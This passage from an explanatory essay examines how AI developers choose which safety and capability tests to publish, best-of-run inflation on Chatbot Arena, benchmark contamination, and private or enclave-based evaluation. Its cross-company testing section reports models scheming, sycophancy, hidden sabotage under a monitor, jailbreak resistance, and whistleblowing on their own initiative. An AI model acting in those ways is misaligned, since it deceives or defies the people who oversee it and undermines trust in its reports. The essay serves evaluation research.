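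Bertomeu, Marinovic and Ma (2020), whose work Smith also cites, fitted voluntary disclosure models to companies' earnings forecasts and found that managers announced bad news more often than the models could explain. The models assume that managers care only about the current share price, but Smith suggests that managers may also want a reputation for being forthcoming or fear lawsuits if they keep quiet.

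AI developers have similar long-term concerns, and several have published accounts of embarrassing incidents. A developer that expects to release many more models might accept a bad score now so that readers trust its good ones later. A developer's silence therefore doesn't prove that it is hiding something, but a regime that relies on candour will get the most from developers that value their reputation.

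### When an organiser benefits from missing scores

University admissions suggest that an institution that allows missing results may sometimes prefer not to see them all. Many American colleges are "test-optional", so applicants can choose whether to submit standardised test scores. Among more than 900 colleges using a common application system, 33% did not require scores by 2019, and 95% did not in the 2021–22 season, during the pandemic, according to Dessein, Frankel and Kartik's slides for *Test-Optional Admissions*.

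Colleges often say that test-optional policies help them admit a more diverse class. This is puzzling, because a college that has the scores can decide how much weight to give them and adjust them for an applicant's background. *The Test-Optional Puzzle* (2025) identifies a broad set of assumptions under which requiring scores is never worse for the college. On those assumptions, a college that dislikes the effect of test scores should give them less weight.

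The published version of *Test-Optional Admissions* (2025) explains test-optional policies by social pressure. Colleges face pressure when "society" dislikes their admissions decisions, and going test-optional can reduce it. For example, a college may want to admit a gifted musician with a poor test score. If the score is on file, critics can point to rejected applicants who did better. If it is missing, critics have to guess the score, and they may guess too high. The college gives up information but faces less criticism for admitting the student it wanted.

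Whether applicants submit their scores then depends heavily on what a college assumes about a missing one. If it treated every missing score as the lowest possible, applicants would have the same reason to submit as Grossman's seller has to label his apples. If it assumes a higher score, applicants who scored below that do better by not submitting.

The organiser of an AI testing regime could have similar motives. A government that wants to use a popular model might prefer a missing deception score to a bad one that critics would expect it to act on. A voluntary body might also accept missing scores because it needs well-known members. This is an analogy, not evidence that any current regime works this way, but it suggests that outsiders should ask who benefits from a test being optional before they blame the developer for skipping it.

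The case for letting an organiser avoid awkward information is much weaker in AI testing than in college admissions. A college can learn about an applicant from grades, essays and references, and a mistaken admission mostly affects a few people. A testing regime may have no good substitute for a missing result on a dangerous ability, and the people at risk include many who never chose to use the model.

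### Telling innocent reasons from concealment

A developer may skip a test because it is irrelevant, expensive, a security risk or badly designed. Each reason has consequences that an outsider can look for.

Of the reasons a developer might give for skipping a test, the easiest to check is that the test is irrelevant to the model. If a model handles only text, skipping an image recognition test doesn't suggest that the developer is hiding a poor result. This reason is less convincing when the developer sells the model for the kind of work the test measures.

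If developers skip tests because of cost, they should skip expensive tests most often, and small developers should skip more than large ones. Expert probing can take weeks, so a small company might reasonably decline it and still take the cheap automated tests. A large company that pays for weeks of work on biology but skips a two-day deception test probably has a reason other than cost. Offering to pay for the test, or to run it on the company's behalf, would help show whether cost is the reason.

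If security is the real concern, the developer should object mainly to who sees the model or the details. It might refuse to publish a biology result but show it to government staff with security clearance, or it might let evaluators work on its premises. A developer that rejects every such arrangement may still fear that its model will be stolen, but it should be able to say what protection would be enough.

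When a developer says it skipped a test because it distrusts it, the reason is harder to judge, because some tests are poor. A developer with a sincere objection should be able to point to flawed questions or bad scoring, and other experts should be able to confirm the flaws. It should also object when its models score well. If a company advertised its last model's score and objected to the test only when the next model was due, readers have reason to be suspicious.

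The timing of a developer's decision to skip a test helps with all four reasons. The decision should be compared with the date on which the developer could first have guessed the result, which is often well before the official test. If Developer E agreed a year ago to take only the biology and hacking tests for all its future models, its missing deception score reveals little about its latest model. If E declined the deception test last week, after months of in-house testing, it may have known roughly what the score would be.

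Later testing can provide better evidence than any of these clues. Once a model is public, outsiders can often run the skipped test or something close to it. If models whose developers skipped the test score about as well as the rest, innocent explanations look more likely. If they regularly score worse, there is more reason for scepticism the next time a developer skips a test. One model's score is weak evidence of why its developer skipped the test, since a developer can have a good reason to skip a test and still have a model that would do badly on it.

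## How far can choosing the tests distort a comparison?

A developer can distort a comparison by choosing which tests its model takes, which can reverse the order of two models even if every published score is accurate. A developer can also run one test many times and report the best result, which inflates the score.

### Choosing which tests to show

Suppose model A would score 80, 80, 40 and 40 on four tests, and model B would score 65 on all of them. B has the higher average, 65 to 60. If A's developer publishes only the first two scores, A appears to lead by 80 to 65, even though both published scores are accurate.

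Comparing the models only on the tests that both took, though usually sensible, doesn't help here because those are the two tests on which A is better. A reader can still work out the range of A's possible averages. Each missing score could be anything from 0 to 100, so A's average over the four tests lies between 40 and 90, and it falls below B's if the missing scores average less than 50. The reader has to guess whether A would do that badly, and nothing in its two scores of 80 suggests that it would.

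B's developer can't gain anything by choosing which scores to publish, since its model looks the same whichever it picks. The practice therefore favors models with uneven results. This is a particular problem for safety, where readers often care more about a model's worst result than its average. A's true average is 20 points below its published average, but its true minimum is 40 points below its published minimum.

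Some evidence suggests that people choose what to show roughly as economists expect. In *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment in which a sender tries to influence a receiver with checkable evidence picked from a larger pool. They designed it to measure the effect of picking favourable evidence separately from the effect of concealing evidence, and the results matched the theory's main qualitative predictions.

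### Reporting the best of many runs

Test scores depend partly on luck. The questions may happen to suit a model, graders may be generous, and the model may answer differently on a second try. Suppose a developer has ten equally good versions of a model and runs each through the same test once. The scores will differ by luck alone. If the developer publishes only the highest score, that score will probably overstate how good the model is.

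If the luck in each run is independent and follows a normal distribution, the expected overstatement depends only on the number of runs and the standard deviation of the luck (roughly, its typical size):

| Number of runs | Expected overstatement by the best run, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 1.5 |
| 27 | 2.0 |
| 50 | 2.2 |

The first few runs add most of the distortion. On a test where luck typically moves a score by 3 points, the best of 10 runs is about 5 points too high, and the best of 50 is only about 2 points higher still.

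A developer may prefer a low score on tests of dangerous abilities. The lowest of ten runs understates a model's hacking ability by as much as the highest overstates it. An evaluator who wants to know the most a model can do has good reason to report the highest run, but readers still need to know how many runs there were.

In practice, versions of a model also differ in quality, so part of the top scorer's lead is usually real. Suppose quality and luck each vary between versions with a standard deviation of 10 points. The top scorer among 27 versions will then score about 28 points above the average version. About 14 of those points reflect higher quality, which users get if the developer releases that version. The other 14 are luck and would disappear, on average, in a retest.

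### What happened on Chatbot Arena

Singh and colleagues studied this kind of selection on Chatbot Arena. Their data covered about 2 million battles (head-to-head votes) and 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. Because the leaderboard's organisers remove private models from the data they release, the researchers collected 5,800 battles from the site themselves in early 2025. They identified anonymous models by asking each one who had made it.

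This method is approximate, since a model can be wrong about its maker. It suggested that Meta had 27 private versions on the main leaderboard and another 16 on the vision leaderboard, and that Google had 10. Reka, a small start-up, had one, and academic labs had none. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they disclosed this.

The organisers turn votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way of ranking players from the results of their matches. Each AI model *i* has a strength π, and the chance that it beats model *j* is:

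P(i beats j) = πᵢ ÷ (πᵢ + πⱼ)

On the leaderboard's scale, a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning a vote. By a rough calculation from this scale, luck alone gives a model's score a standard deviation of about 11 points after 1,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, and about 6 after 3,000. The best of 27 equally good versions would therefore score about 22 points too high after 1,000 votes each, or 13 after 3,000.

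Singh and colleagues simulated a family of versions with an average score of 1,200 and recorded the best score as the number of versions grew. They report a gain of about 50 points from 20 versions in one place and about 100 points from 10 versions in another. These figures imply standard deviations between versions of about 27 and 65 points. LMArena objected that the researchers had chosen the spread arbitrarily, so the size of the gain came from their assumption and not from the leaderboard. This is a good objection, because the simulation shows that selection raises scores but can't show by how much.

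LMArena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which shrinks to zero as new votes arrive. The rough calculation gives a close figure, 14 points, for the same numbers, so LMArena is probably right about how much luck can add to a score.

The researchers also tested this on the real leaderboard. They submitted the same version of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B twice, without telling the organisers that the entries were identical. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models between them. LMArena correctly replied that the margins of error overlap, so the scores are no evidence of a real difference. With this much random error, two identical models would typically score about 12 points apart. But a developer that published only the higher score would still move ahead of four models. When models are this close, even the small gains that LMArena acknowledges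 can change a ranking.

In a second trial, the researchers submitted two versions of Aya-Vision-32B, both serious candidates for release. The versions scored 1,059 and 1,097, and nine other models ranked between them. Some of that gap may be a real difference in quality.

LMArena argues that any large gain must come from real improvement, and that helping developers find their best version is good. But a version can be better at winning votes without being better at much else. Willison (2025) quotes LMArena's statement that Meta should have made it clearer that its Llama 4 entry was customised to appeal to human voters. More votes from the same kind of voter would not correct for this customisation.

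Private testing also gives developers data about the test. Cohere collected 5.9% of the prompts with one version on the leaderboard and 19.4% with three. To measure how much such data helps, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small model on mixtures containing 0%, 30% and 70% leaderboard data. They compared the copies with another small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the leaderboard's users. The copies won 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% of the comparisons, respectively. Their scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell slightly, so the gains seem mostly specific to this test.

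LMArena answered that ArenaHard is a fixed set of prompts with an AI judge and does not represent the live leaderboard. The researchers point to a 98.6% correlation between ArenaHard results and leaderboard rankings. But a correlation across ordinary models doesn't guarantee that gains from special training would carry over, so the effect on live scores is uncertain.

LMArena first promised to mark a model's score as provisional if its developer had tested more than ten versions at once, until the model had 2,000 fresh votes. Under the current policy, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, the score of any model that collected votes before release is "preliminary" until the model has enough fresh votes. The policy doesn't specify how many. If the old votes still count, an equal number of fresh votes will halve the part of the score that came from selecting a lucky run.

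Arena still allows private runs and sends developers the results privately. Its only published limit on these runs is its capacity. Developers can withdraw an unreleased model during a test, but nobody can stop the test of a public model. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every score permanently and to cap the number of private versions, such as at three at a time. Publication matters more than the cap, because the best of three scores is still about 0.8 standard deviations too high if readers see only that score.

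### Placing models on one scale when scores are missing

Statisticians have long had to compare people who sat different exams. In item response theory, the chance that someone answers a question correctly depends on the person's ability and the question's difficulty. Estimating both at once lets statisticians compare two people who never answered the same question.

The research group Epoch AI uses a similar approach for its Epoch Capabilities Index, which gives each AI model a single score for general ability. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the underlying equation:

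score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α controls how steeply scores rise with capability. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0% and 100%. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. If α is 1, a model one unit above the difficulty scores about 73%, and a model one unit below scores about 27%.

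Suppose an easy benchmark has a difficulty of 0 and a hard one has a difficulty of 2. A model that scores 73% on the easy benchmark and another that scores 27% on the hard one both have a capability of 1, even though they have no test in common. This comparison only works if other models have been tested on both benchmarks, because their scores show how much harder one is than the other. The researchers therefore left out any model with results on three benchmarks or fewer.

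The method can work even when many scores are missing. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, so about four-fifths of the possible scores were missing. The rankings still broadly matched users' experience of the models. On benchmarks with more than 25 scores, the equation explained about 71% of the variation on average.

Ho and colleagues use a model's average score on each benchmark, whereas item response theory uses its answers to individual questions. Splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would therefore make it count about twice as much without adding any information. A custodian that runs pooled tests would have the models' answers to every question and could avoid this problem.

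Whether a missing score distorts the comparison depends on why it is missing. If a developer skips a test to save money, the other scores still give a fair estimate. A developer can also skip a hard test for a weak model without much distortion, because the equation already accounts for difficulty. The estimate goes wrong when a developer skips a test on which its model would do worse than its other scores predict.

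Models A and B from the earlier example show how large the distortion can be. Suppose all four tests have a difficulty of 0 and α is 1. If both developers publish every score, A's estimated capability is 0.41 and B's is 0.62, so B is correctly ahead. If A's developer publishes only the two scores of 80, A's estimate rises to 1.39, above B's. The equation then predicts that A would score 80 on the tests it skipped, where it would actually score 40, and readers could not detect this error from A's published results.

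Skipped tests can also distort the results of developers that took every test. Suppose five models each score 50 on a long list of other tests, but would score 70, 60, 50, 40 and 30 on a deception test where higher means more honest. If all five take it, the average is 50 and the middle model looks typical. If the two weakest skip it, the average rises to 60, so the test looks easier than it is and the middle model looks worse than its peers. Developer E's missing results can therefore affect comparisons that don't involve E when the scale is fitted to everyone's results.

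Singh and colleagues simulated four models competing on two kinds of task, with the mix shifting from one kind to the other. When they retired model D halfway through, model A finished lower in the ranking than it should have, and B and C finished higher. Arena now keeps a public list of retired models and reweights its data to allow for how often each model appears. But reweighting can't supply votes that a retired model never received on newer prompts.

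These problems are worse when a single number describes models poorly. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images, while Gemini models tended to do the reverse. A developer that knows its model's weak subjects can skip the tests that cover them. A single number may describe safety even less well, since a model that is good at hacking isn't necessarily dishonest.

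Epoch AI acknowledges in its *FAQ* that developers may report only flattering scores, which could bias its index. Its main defence is to run many tests itself and take others from independent leaderboards, which publish results whether they are good or bad. According to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, developers' own reports supply the scores for only 14 of the index's 59 benchmarks, and most of those are older tests. The index uses a model's highest score across different settings, which makes sense for measuring the most a model can do but favours models that have been run in more settings.

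Safety results are too sparse for this method. Epoch AI's minimum of four scores would exclude at least six of the seven models in Stanford HAI's table of safety results, and two developers that each reported two tests might have none in common. Reports on chemical and biological tests have gaps too, as the STREAM comparison showed. Someone has to run the missing tests or persuade developers to publish results they already have, because better statistics can't fill these gaps.

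### When hidden testing helps the decision-maker

Requiring developers to publish every run would stop them from reporting only the best one. It might also lead them to run fewer tests and skip some that would have found something dangerous. Economists have studied when this drawback outweighs the benefit.

*Strategic Disclosure of Research Results* (Henry, 2009) models a biased researcher who can report results selectively. When the audience can't see how much research was done, the researcher has to do more and, in equilibrium, discloses everything. This is worse for the researcher, but the extra research can benefit society, so a rule requiring disclosure can do harm. Disclosure rules look better in other cases the paper identifies, where the researcher does withhold evidence.

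Private testing can be informative even when bad results stay hidden. *Strategic private experimentation* (Felgenhauer and Schulte, 2014) showed that an agent can persuade a decision-maker by presenting enough favourable results, provided each test is accurate enough, because a bad product would need many lucky results to match a good one. But if the agent can present only a limited number of results and has too much at stake, it cannot persuade the decision-maker. A company with billions of dollars depending on one score would keep testing until it got a good one, so the score would be weak evidence of quality.

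Felgenhauer and Loerke (2017), in *Bayesian persuasion with private experimentation*, let the sender design the experiments as well. In the equilibria they studied, private experiments persuaded the receiver less often than public ones but gave the receiver better information.

*Hidden Testing and Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Herresthal, 2022) examines when hidden testing leaves a regulator better off. In its model, a company can test a product until a deadline, and the regulator then decides whether to withdraw it. Both want to keep a safe product and withdraw an unsafe one, but the regulator requires a higher probability of safety than the company does to keep it. Testing is free and may prove the product safe or unsafe. If it proves neither, both sides become less confident that the product is safe.

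In a simplified version with one test, suppose an AI model has an 80% chance of being safe. The regulator will keep it on the market if that chance is at least 75%, while its developer would do so at 30%. The test proves a safe model safe 60% of the time and an unsafe model unsafe 30% of the time. Otherwise the result is inconclusive, which lowers the chance that the model is safe to about 70%. The regulator would then withdraw the model against the developer's wishes.

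If the test is public, the developer does better by not running it, because the regulator leaves untested models on the market. Of 1,000 models, all 200 unsafe ones stay on the market. If the test is hidden, the developer runs it and reports the result only when it proves the model is unsafe, because then the developer also wants to withdraw the model. The regulator removes 60 unsafe models and can reasonably leave the other 940 on the market, because 85% of them are safe. Both sides are better off than under public testing.

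The result changes if the developer's own standard is closer to the regulator's. With a standard of 65%, the developer cares enough about finding danger to run the test even in public, so the regulator would see every result and could withdraw models after inconclusive ones. Hidden testing makes the regulator worse off here because it lets the developer conceal the inconclusive results. In this example, hidden testing helps the regulator if the developer's standard is below about 62%, hurts it between 62% and 70%, and makes no difference above that.

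Herresthal therefore finds a benefit only under specific conditions. The regulator must be willing to keep the product on the market both before any testing and after the company says nothing. The disagreement between the regulator and the company must be large, but the company must still want to withdraw a product it knows is dangerous. If the company would keep selling the product whatever the tests showed, hidden testing gives the regulator no advantage.

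The benefit also depends on the company being free not to test. In the example, the regulator would do best by requiring the test and seeing every result. Herresthal's argument therefore doesn't justify hiding the results of a compulsory test. It applies better to today's AI arrangements, where developers can usually decline to test, and to private searches for dangerous behaviour. It is a weaker defence of private leaderboard runs, where developers mostly want a high score and a bad result rarely leads anyone to withdraw a dangerous product.

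Herresthal also found that, when hidden testing beats public testing, partial secrecy is even better for the regulator. The regulator should see the company's findings with a probability just low enough that the company keeps testing, which is about 10% in the simplified example. This probability has to be lower when the two disagree more, so the regulator can inspect less often when it has less trust in the company's judgement.

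## Should the tests themselves be pooled or kept private?

A shared regime should usually hide its questions from developers and publish what each test measures and how well it works. Developers can train a model on questions they have seen, which makes its score misleading. But if outsiders know nothing about a test, they have little reason to trust its scores.

### What each choice costs

If anyone can read a test's questions, outsiders can check them for wrong answers, unfair wording and missing topics, and can rerun the test on other models. But developers can also rerun it and adjust a model until its score improves.

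A developer can also inflate a score by accident, because a published test may end up in the huge collections of text that language models learn from. This is known as contamination. In an example from *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* (Truong, Wang and colleagues), GPT-4 solved ten out of ten older problems from the programming site Codeforces and none of ten recent ones. It had probably memorised the older ones. Contamination seems to be common. Xu and colleagues (2024) found strong evidence of leaked test data in roughly half of the 31 models they examined, according to *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026).

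Contamination of a safety test can hide a danger, because a model that has learned to refuse 500 published requests for help with weapons may still answer one that isn't on the list. The questions themselves can also be hazardous, since a hacking test may describe attacks that work. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, warn that leaks of such tests could harm national security. That risk is a reason to hide some questions even from people who will never train a model.

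Private questions avoid most of these problems, but outsiders can't tell whether the questions are good or whether they favour a particular model.

Sharing the questions only among a regime's members is probably the worst option, because the developers whose models will be tested can read them and the public can't check them. A pooled test is safer if its custodian doesn't build competing models.

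### Private questions and a public design

Truong and colleagues recommend that a regime keep a test's content private and publish its design. The content is the questions, the answers and the rules for scoring answers. The design is what the test is meant to measure and the evidence that it does so.

The paper reports no experiment. It reviews economic models of incentives and compares five existing tests. One is the SAT, the American college admissions test, which the researchers treat as a good precedent. Its organiser keeps current questions secret but publishes detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict college grades. The researchers rated the other four:

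| Test | Privacy of content | Openness of design |
|---|---|---|
| NIST's face recognition test | Medium to high | Moderate |
| SEAL, Scale AI's leaderboards | High | Low to moderate |
| Chatbot Arena | Medium to high | Moderate |
| HELM, Stanford's open collection of tests | Low | High |

None of the four combines highly private content with a highly open design. AI tests also need stricter secrecy than the SAT, because students remember only a little of an exam, while testing a model over the internet sends every question to the developer's computers, which may store it.

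Some economic models also support keeping part of the scoring secret. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018) studied an organiser that announces it will choose at random between two ways of weighting the results. Suppose a regime scores models on honesty and on refusing dangerous requests. Developers who know that honesty counts for 90% of the score may neglect refusals, but a cautious developer will work on both if either might count for 90%. The random choice can work better than the best scheme with weights known in advance when developers dislike risk and know more than the organiser about their own strengths.

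Secrecy can also backfire. Ghalme and colleagues (2021), cited by Truong and colleagues, found that hiding a decision rule made its decisions less accurate, particularly when the organiser didn't know what people believed the rule to be. Bechavod and colleagues (2022) found that groups that share information can work out a hidden rule, some better than others. A large developer that submits many models could gain a similar advantage over a small one.

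This is a good case for hiding questions, but a weaker one for hiding scoring rules. Truong and colleagues blame Chatbot Arena's public scoring formula for encouraging developers to optimise for the leaderboard, but Meta's customised Llama 4 entry would have done well under almost any vote-based formula. A secret rule also makes it hard to check whether the organiser changed it after seeing the results. A regime that wants to hide its rule could at least give an auditor a copy before testing starts.

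Some people favour full openness and would deal with contamination by constantly adding new questions. This can work if good questions are easy to write. It is less practical for a biology test whose questions require rare expertise to write and should stay private anyway.

### Using pooled and private tests together

A private test can show whether a developer has fitted its model too closely to a pooled test. Suppose a model scores 85 on a pooled test that developers have seen and 60 on a private test of the same skills. The private test may be harder, but if other models' scores fall by only 5 points on average, about 20 points of the first model's pooled score may come from familiarity with the test.

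The private test has to be fairly large for this to work. With 100 questions in each test, the model's drop has a standard deviation of about 6 points from luck alone. Luck could therefore easily produce an excess of 5 points but is unlikely to produce one of 20.

The comparison also works only if developers take both tests. If the private test is optional, a developer that has trained on the pooled questions has the strongest reason to skip it. The private test will then mainly identify developers who didn't realise their scores were inflated.

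Developers may also have reasons to contribute weak tests to the pool and keep their best ones. A good test is expensive to write, and it loses much of its value once competitors can train on it. It may also reveal flaws in its developer's own model. If every member reasons this way, the pooled tests will be easy and all the models will look safe.

Developers sometimes publish strong tests. Anthropic, for example, has released SHADE-Arena, which measures whether a model can carry out a harmful task without a monitor noticing. Bowman and colleagues argue that publishing tests can be more practical than coordinating closely with another company. But outsiders can't tell which tests a developer has kept private, so releasing one strong test doesn't show that the developer has shared its best work.

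Whoever wrote a test may also have an advantage on it. A developer that has used a test for months has probably fixed many of the failures the test revealed. The advantage can also be indirect. Scale AI runs SEAL and also sells training data, and Truong and colleagues worry that its clients' models may have been trained on tasks that resemble the test.

### OpenAI's access to FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of very difficult mathematics problems that Epoch AI introduced in November 2024. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of them, when the previous best was about 2%. Epoch AI disclosed the same day that OpenAI had funded the benchmark.

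OpenAI had also received many of the problems and solutions before it announced o3's score, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. Mathematicians who wrote the problems had signed agreements to keep them secret. Most believed only Epoch AI would use their work, according to an online post that The Decoder cites.

In a reply quoted in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch AI said that its contract had limited what it could disclose, but that it should have insisted on being open with contributors. It also said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems.

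A developer that promises not to train on a test can still gain an advantage by using its problems to compare versions of a model or decide which skills need more work. OpenAI said that it had not used FrontierMath data to guide the development of o3, which would rule out these uses too. There is no public evidence that the statement was false, but outsiders had no way to check it.

In January 2025, Epoch AI described its terms with OpenAI in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It had access to the problems and their solutions, except for a holdout set reserved for independent checks. Epoch AI could still test any model and publish the results.

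The planned holdout was 50 additional problems. OpenAI would also own these and could read them, but Epoch AI would withhold the solutions. The economist Paul Romer objected to this in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, arguing that the proper check was to give o3 problems that nobody at OpenAI had seen.

Romer has a point, since a company that can read a problem can pay mathematicians to solve it. But his check would work only once for each problem, because if Epoch AI tests a model through OpenAI's service, OpenAI receives the problem. The organisers of ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, dealt with this by testing o3 on a "semi-private" set and keeping a fully private set away from companies' services, as Bucknall and colleagues describe.

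Fifty problems are also too few to detect modest score inflation. A model that can really solve 25% of such problems will, by chance, solve seven or fewer of the 50 (at most 14%) about one time in twenty, so a fall from 25% to 14% would be suspicious but not conclusive. The holdout could still expose a model that owed nearly all of its score to memorised solutions.

### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

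The 2025 exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic shows what companies can learn from each other's private tests, and why they can't easily use them to rank models. Anthropic tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each company also ran its tests on its own models for comparison.

Both companies used public services for software developers, which lack some of the safeguards in products such as ChatGPT. Each company also relaxed some of its external safety filters so that the other could finish its tests. The results therefore describe the models more than the products that most people use.

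Anthropic's largest test used a version of Claude to play a user and invent unusual situations. It produced about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns with each model and 250 longer ones. Another copy of Claude scored them, usually without being told which model it was judging. OpenAI used a wider range of tests. To study scheming, meaning covert misbehaviour such as lying about finished work, it ran 13 scenarios 100 times each.

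| Test | Main finding | What limits the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated conversations (Anthropic) | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 helped with misuse most readily; every model except o3 had some trouble with sycophancy | Anthropic had built the test software for Claude |
| Hidden sabotage (Anthropic) | Claude models succeeded much more often | The software discarded the models' reasoning between turns, which may have hurt o3 and o4-mini |
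| Conflicting instructions (OpenAI) | Claude models did slightly better than o3 | OpenAI had designed the attacks against its own models |
| Attempts to bypass safeguards (OpenAI) | Claude models resisted less well than o3 and o4-mini | On one test, grading errors explained most of the gap |
| Factual questions without web search (OpenAI) | Claude models declined up to 70% of questions; o3 and o4-mini answered more and made more errors | Models usually have web search for such questions |
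| Scheming (OpenAI) | o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 did best | OpenAI had developed most scenarios against its smaller reasoning models |

Neither company found a model that was severely misaligned, though both saw worrying behaviour in each other's models and their own.

A developer's tests can favor its own models or disadvantage them. Anthropic's software put OpenAI's models at a disadvantage, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors with tools in about 6% of all transcripts. But developers also design tests around the known weaknesses of their own models. OpenAI's testers found their attacks by probing particular OpenAI models, then replayed them on Claude, which may have different weaknesses that those attacks missed.

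Even the same model could be tested under different settings in the two reports. Anthropic switched off Claude's extended reasoning for its main test, while OpenAI usually left it on. This mattered in OpenAI's scheming test, where Claude Opus 4 did worse with reasoning than without. Anthropic also left out OpenAI's o3-pro because the model wasn't compatible with Anthropic's software.

Both companies warned against precise comparisons. The exchange was more useful for finding problems that a developer's own staff might not have looked for. OpenAI, for example, valued Anthropic's tests of whistleblowing, in which a model reports apparent wrongdoing to outsiders on its own initiative. A tester needs only a few clear examples to show that a model can behave this way, so identical conditions across models matter less.

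Bowman and colleagues expect such exchanges to remain a small part of Anthropic's testing because they take a lot of coordination. OpenAI found the tests fairly easy to run but thought common software and standards would help, and suggested that government institutes could provide them.

### Letting a custodian run everyone's tests

A custodian could run each member's private tests on every member's model. Members would give their tests to the custodian and never see each other's questions. The programme described in NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* already works similarly.

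This arrangement makes it easier to deal with the advantage a developer has on its own test. Suppose five developers contribute one test each and all of them take every test. The custodian gets 25 results, five of which are developers' scores on their own tests. If it ignores those five, each developer is judged only on rivals' tests. A fair comparison between two developers can then use the three tests that neither of them wrote. With only two developers, as in the 2025 exchange, there is no such test.

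A rival might still write a test that targets a competitor's known weakness. The custodian could look for tests that rank the models very differently from the other tests. But it shouldn't discard a test for that reason alone, because an unusual test may be the only one that measures a real danger. The custodian would need experts to read and judge the questions.

The custodian also needs access to the models, which developers want to protect. Bucknall and colleagues call the general difficulty the mutual privacy problem. A model's owner, M, has a set of information that it wants to hide from the evaluator (P_M) and another that it needs from the evaluator (R_M). The evaluator, E, has the corresponding sets P_E and R_E. The problem is mutual when each side needs something that the other wants to hide:

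P_M ∩ R_E ≠ ∅ and P_E ∩ R_M ≠ ∅

The symbol ∩ means the overlap between two sets, and ≠ ∅ means it isn't empty. Developers usually want to hide a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, because anyone who copies them can run the model. They may also want to hide the training data and the details of their safeguards. Evaluators can often test more thoroughly if they see some of this or get a version of the model without safeguards.

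Evaluators want to hide their questions and methods from developers. Bucknall and colleagues draw a parallel with Volkswagen's emissions scandal, in which cars detected the conditions of an official test and changed how their emission controls worked. Knowing the test procedure in detail probably made this easier. A developer may not need to read an evaluator's questions, but it may want to watch the testing to make sure the evaluator stays within agreed limits and protects the model. If it watches everything, it also sees the questions.

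Current practice mostly favours developers. Evaluators usually send their questions through the developer's service and have to trust the developer's promise not to keep them. Since most testing is voluntary, a developer can also reject an evaluator's terms and decline the test.

Some secrecy can make a test worse. After reading an outside evaluator's report, Anthropic concluded that it could have helped the evaluator find more worrying behaviour if it had known more about the evaluator's approach. Bucknall and colleagues reply that evaluators could get many of the same benefits from better access to the model, even if they sometimes rediscover what the developer already knows. Their reply seems right for a final test, but while evaluators are still designing the test, the developer's advice may be worth the loss of secrecy.

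A neutral custodian that sees both sides' secrets could solve the mutual privacy problem without new technology, but developers would have to give up some control, and everyone would have to trust the custodian. A theft from it could expose several companies' models and all the regime's tests at once.

### How confidential computing can hide both sides' secrets

Confidential computing reduces the need for a person or organisation that sees everything. It uses a secure enclave, a protected area of a computer whose contents are hidden even from whoever owns the machine. Trask and colleagues explain how a developer and an evaluator can use one:

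1. The chip's manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip. The chip uses them to produce digital signatures, which anyone can check against the manufacturer's certificates.
2. When the enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and encrypts everything in the enclave's memory. The cloud company that runs the computer cannot read it.
3. The chip computes a "hash" of the enclave's software, a short fingerprint that changes if the software changes, and signs it. The developer and the evaluator each compare the hash with that of the software they agreed to use. This check is called attestation.
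4. If the hashes match, the developer sends the model's weights and the evaluator sends the questions, both through encrypted connections. Each side also submits the code it wants to run.
5. Both sides review and approve the code.
6. The enclave runs the test, sends the results to whoever the two sides chose beforehand, and shuts down.

The fifth step is difficult because the code may contain trade secrets too. If the evaluator can't read the developer's code, it can't check whether that code copies the questions and sends them out. Trask and colleagues' solution is to let each side black out parts of its code. Software then checks that the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave.

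The two sides still have to trust the chip's manufacturer, whose lowest-level software is secret. They also have to assume the manufacturer and the cloud company won't work together to break the protection. Ideally, outsiders can rebuild the rest of the software from public code and confirm they get the same hash. Without this, a matching hash shows only that the software hasn't changed, not what it does.

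### Google DeepMind's double-blind pilot

Google DeepMind announced a test of this kind on 27 August 2026. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes it as the first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, "frontier class" model. A 2024 trial involving Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute used only public material: the old GPT-2 model and part of a biology dataset, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. OpenMined is the nonprofit that makes the software used in both tests.

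Two organisations tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small, cheap Google model. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) used questions from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons. The questions covered hazards such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm, and came from a reserve that no model had processed. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own private questions about harmful content in Singapore's context.

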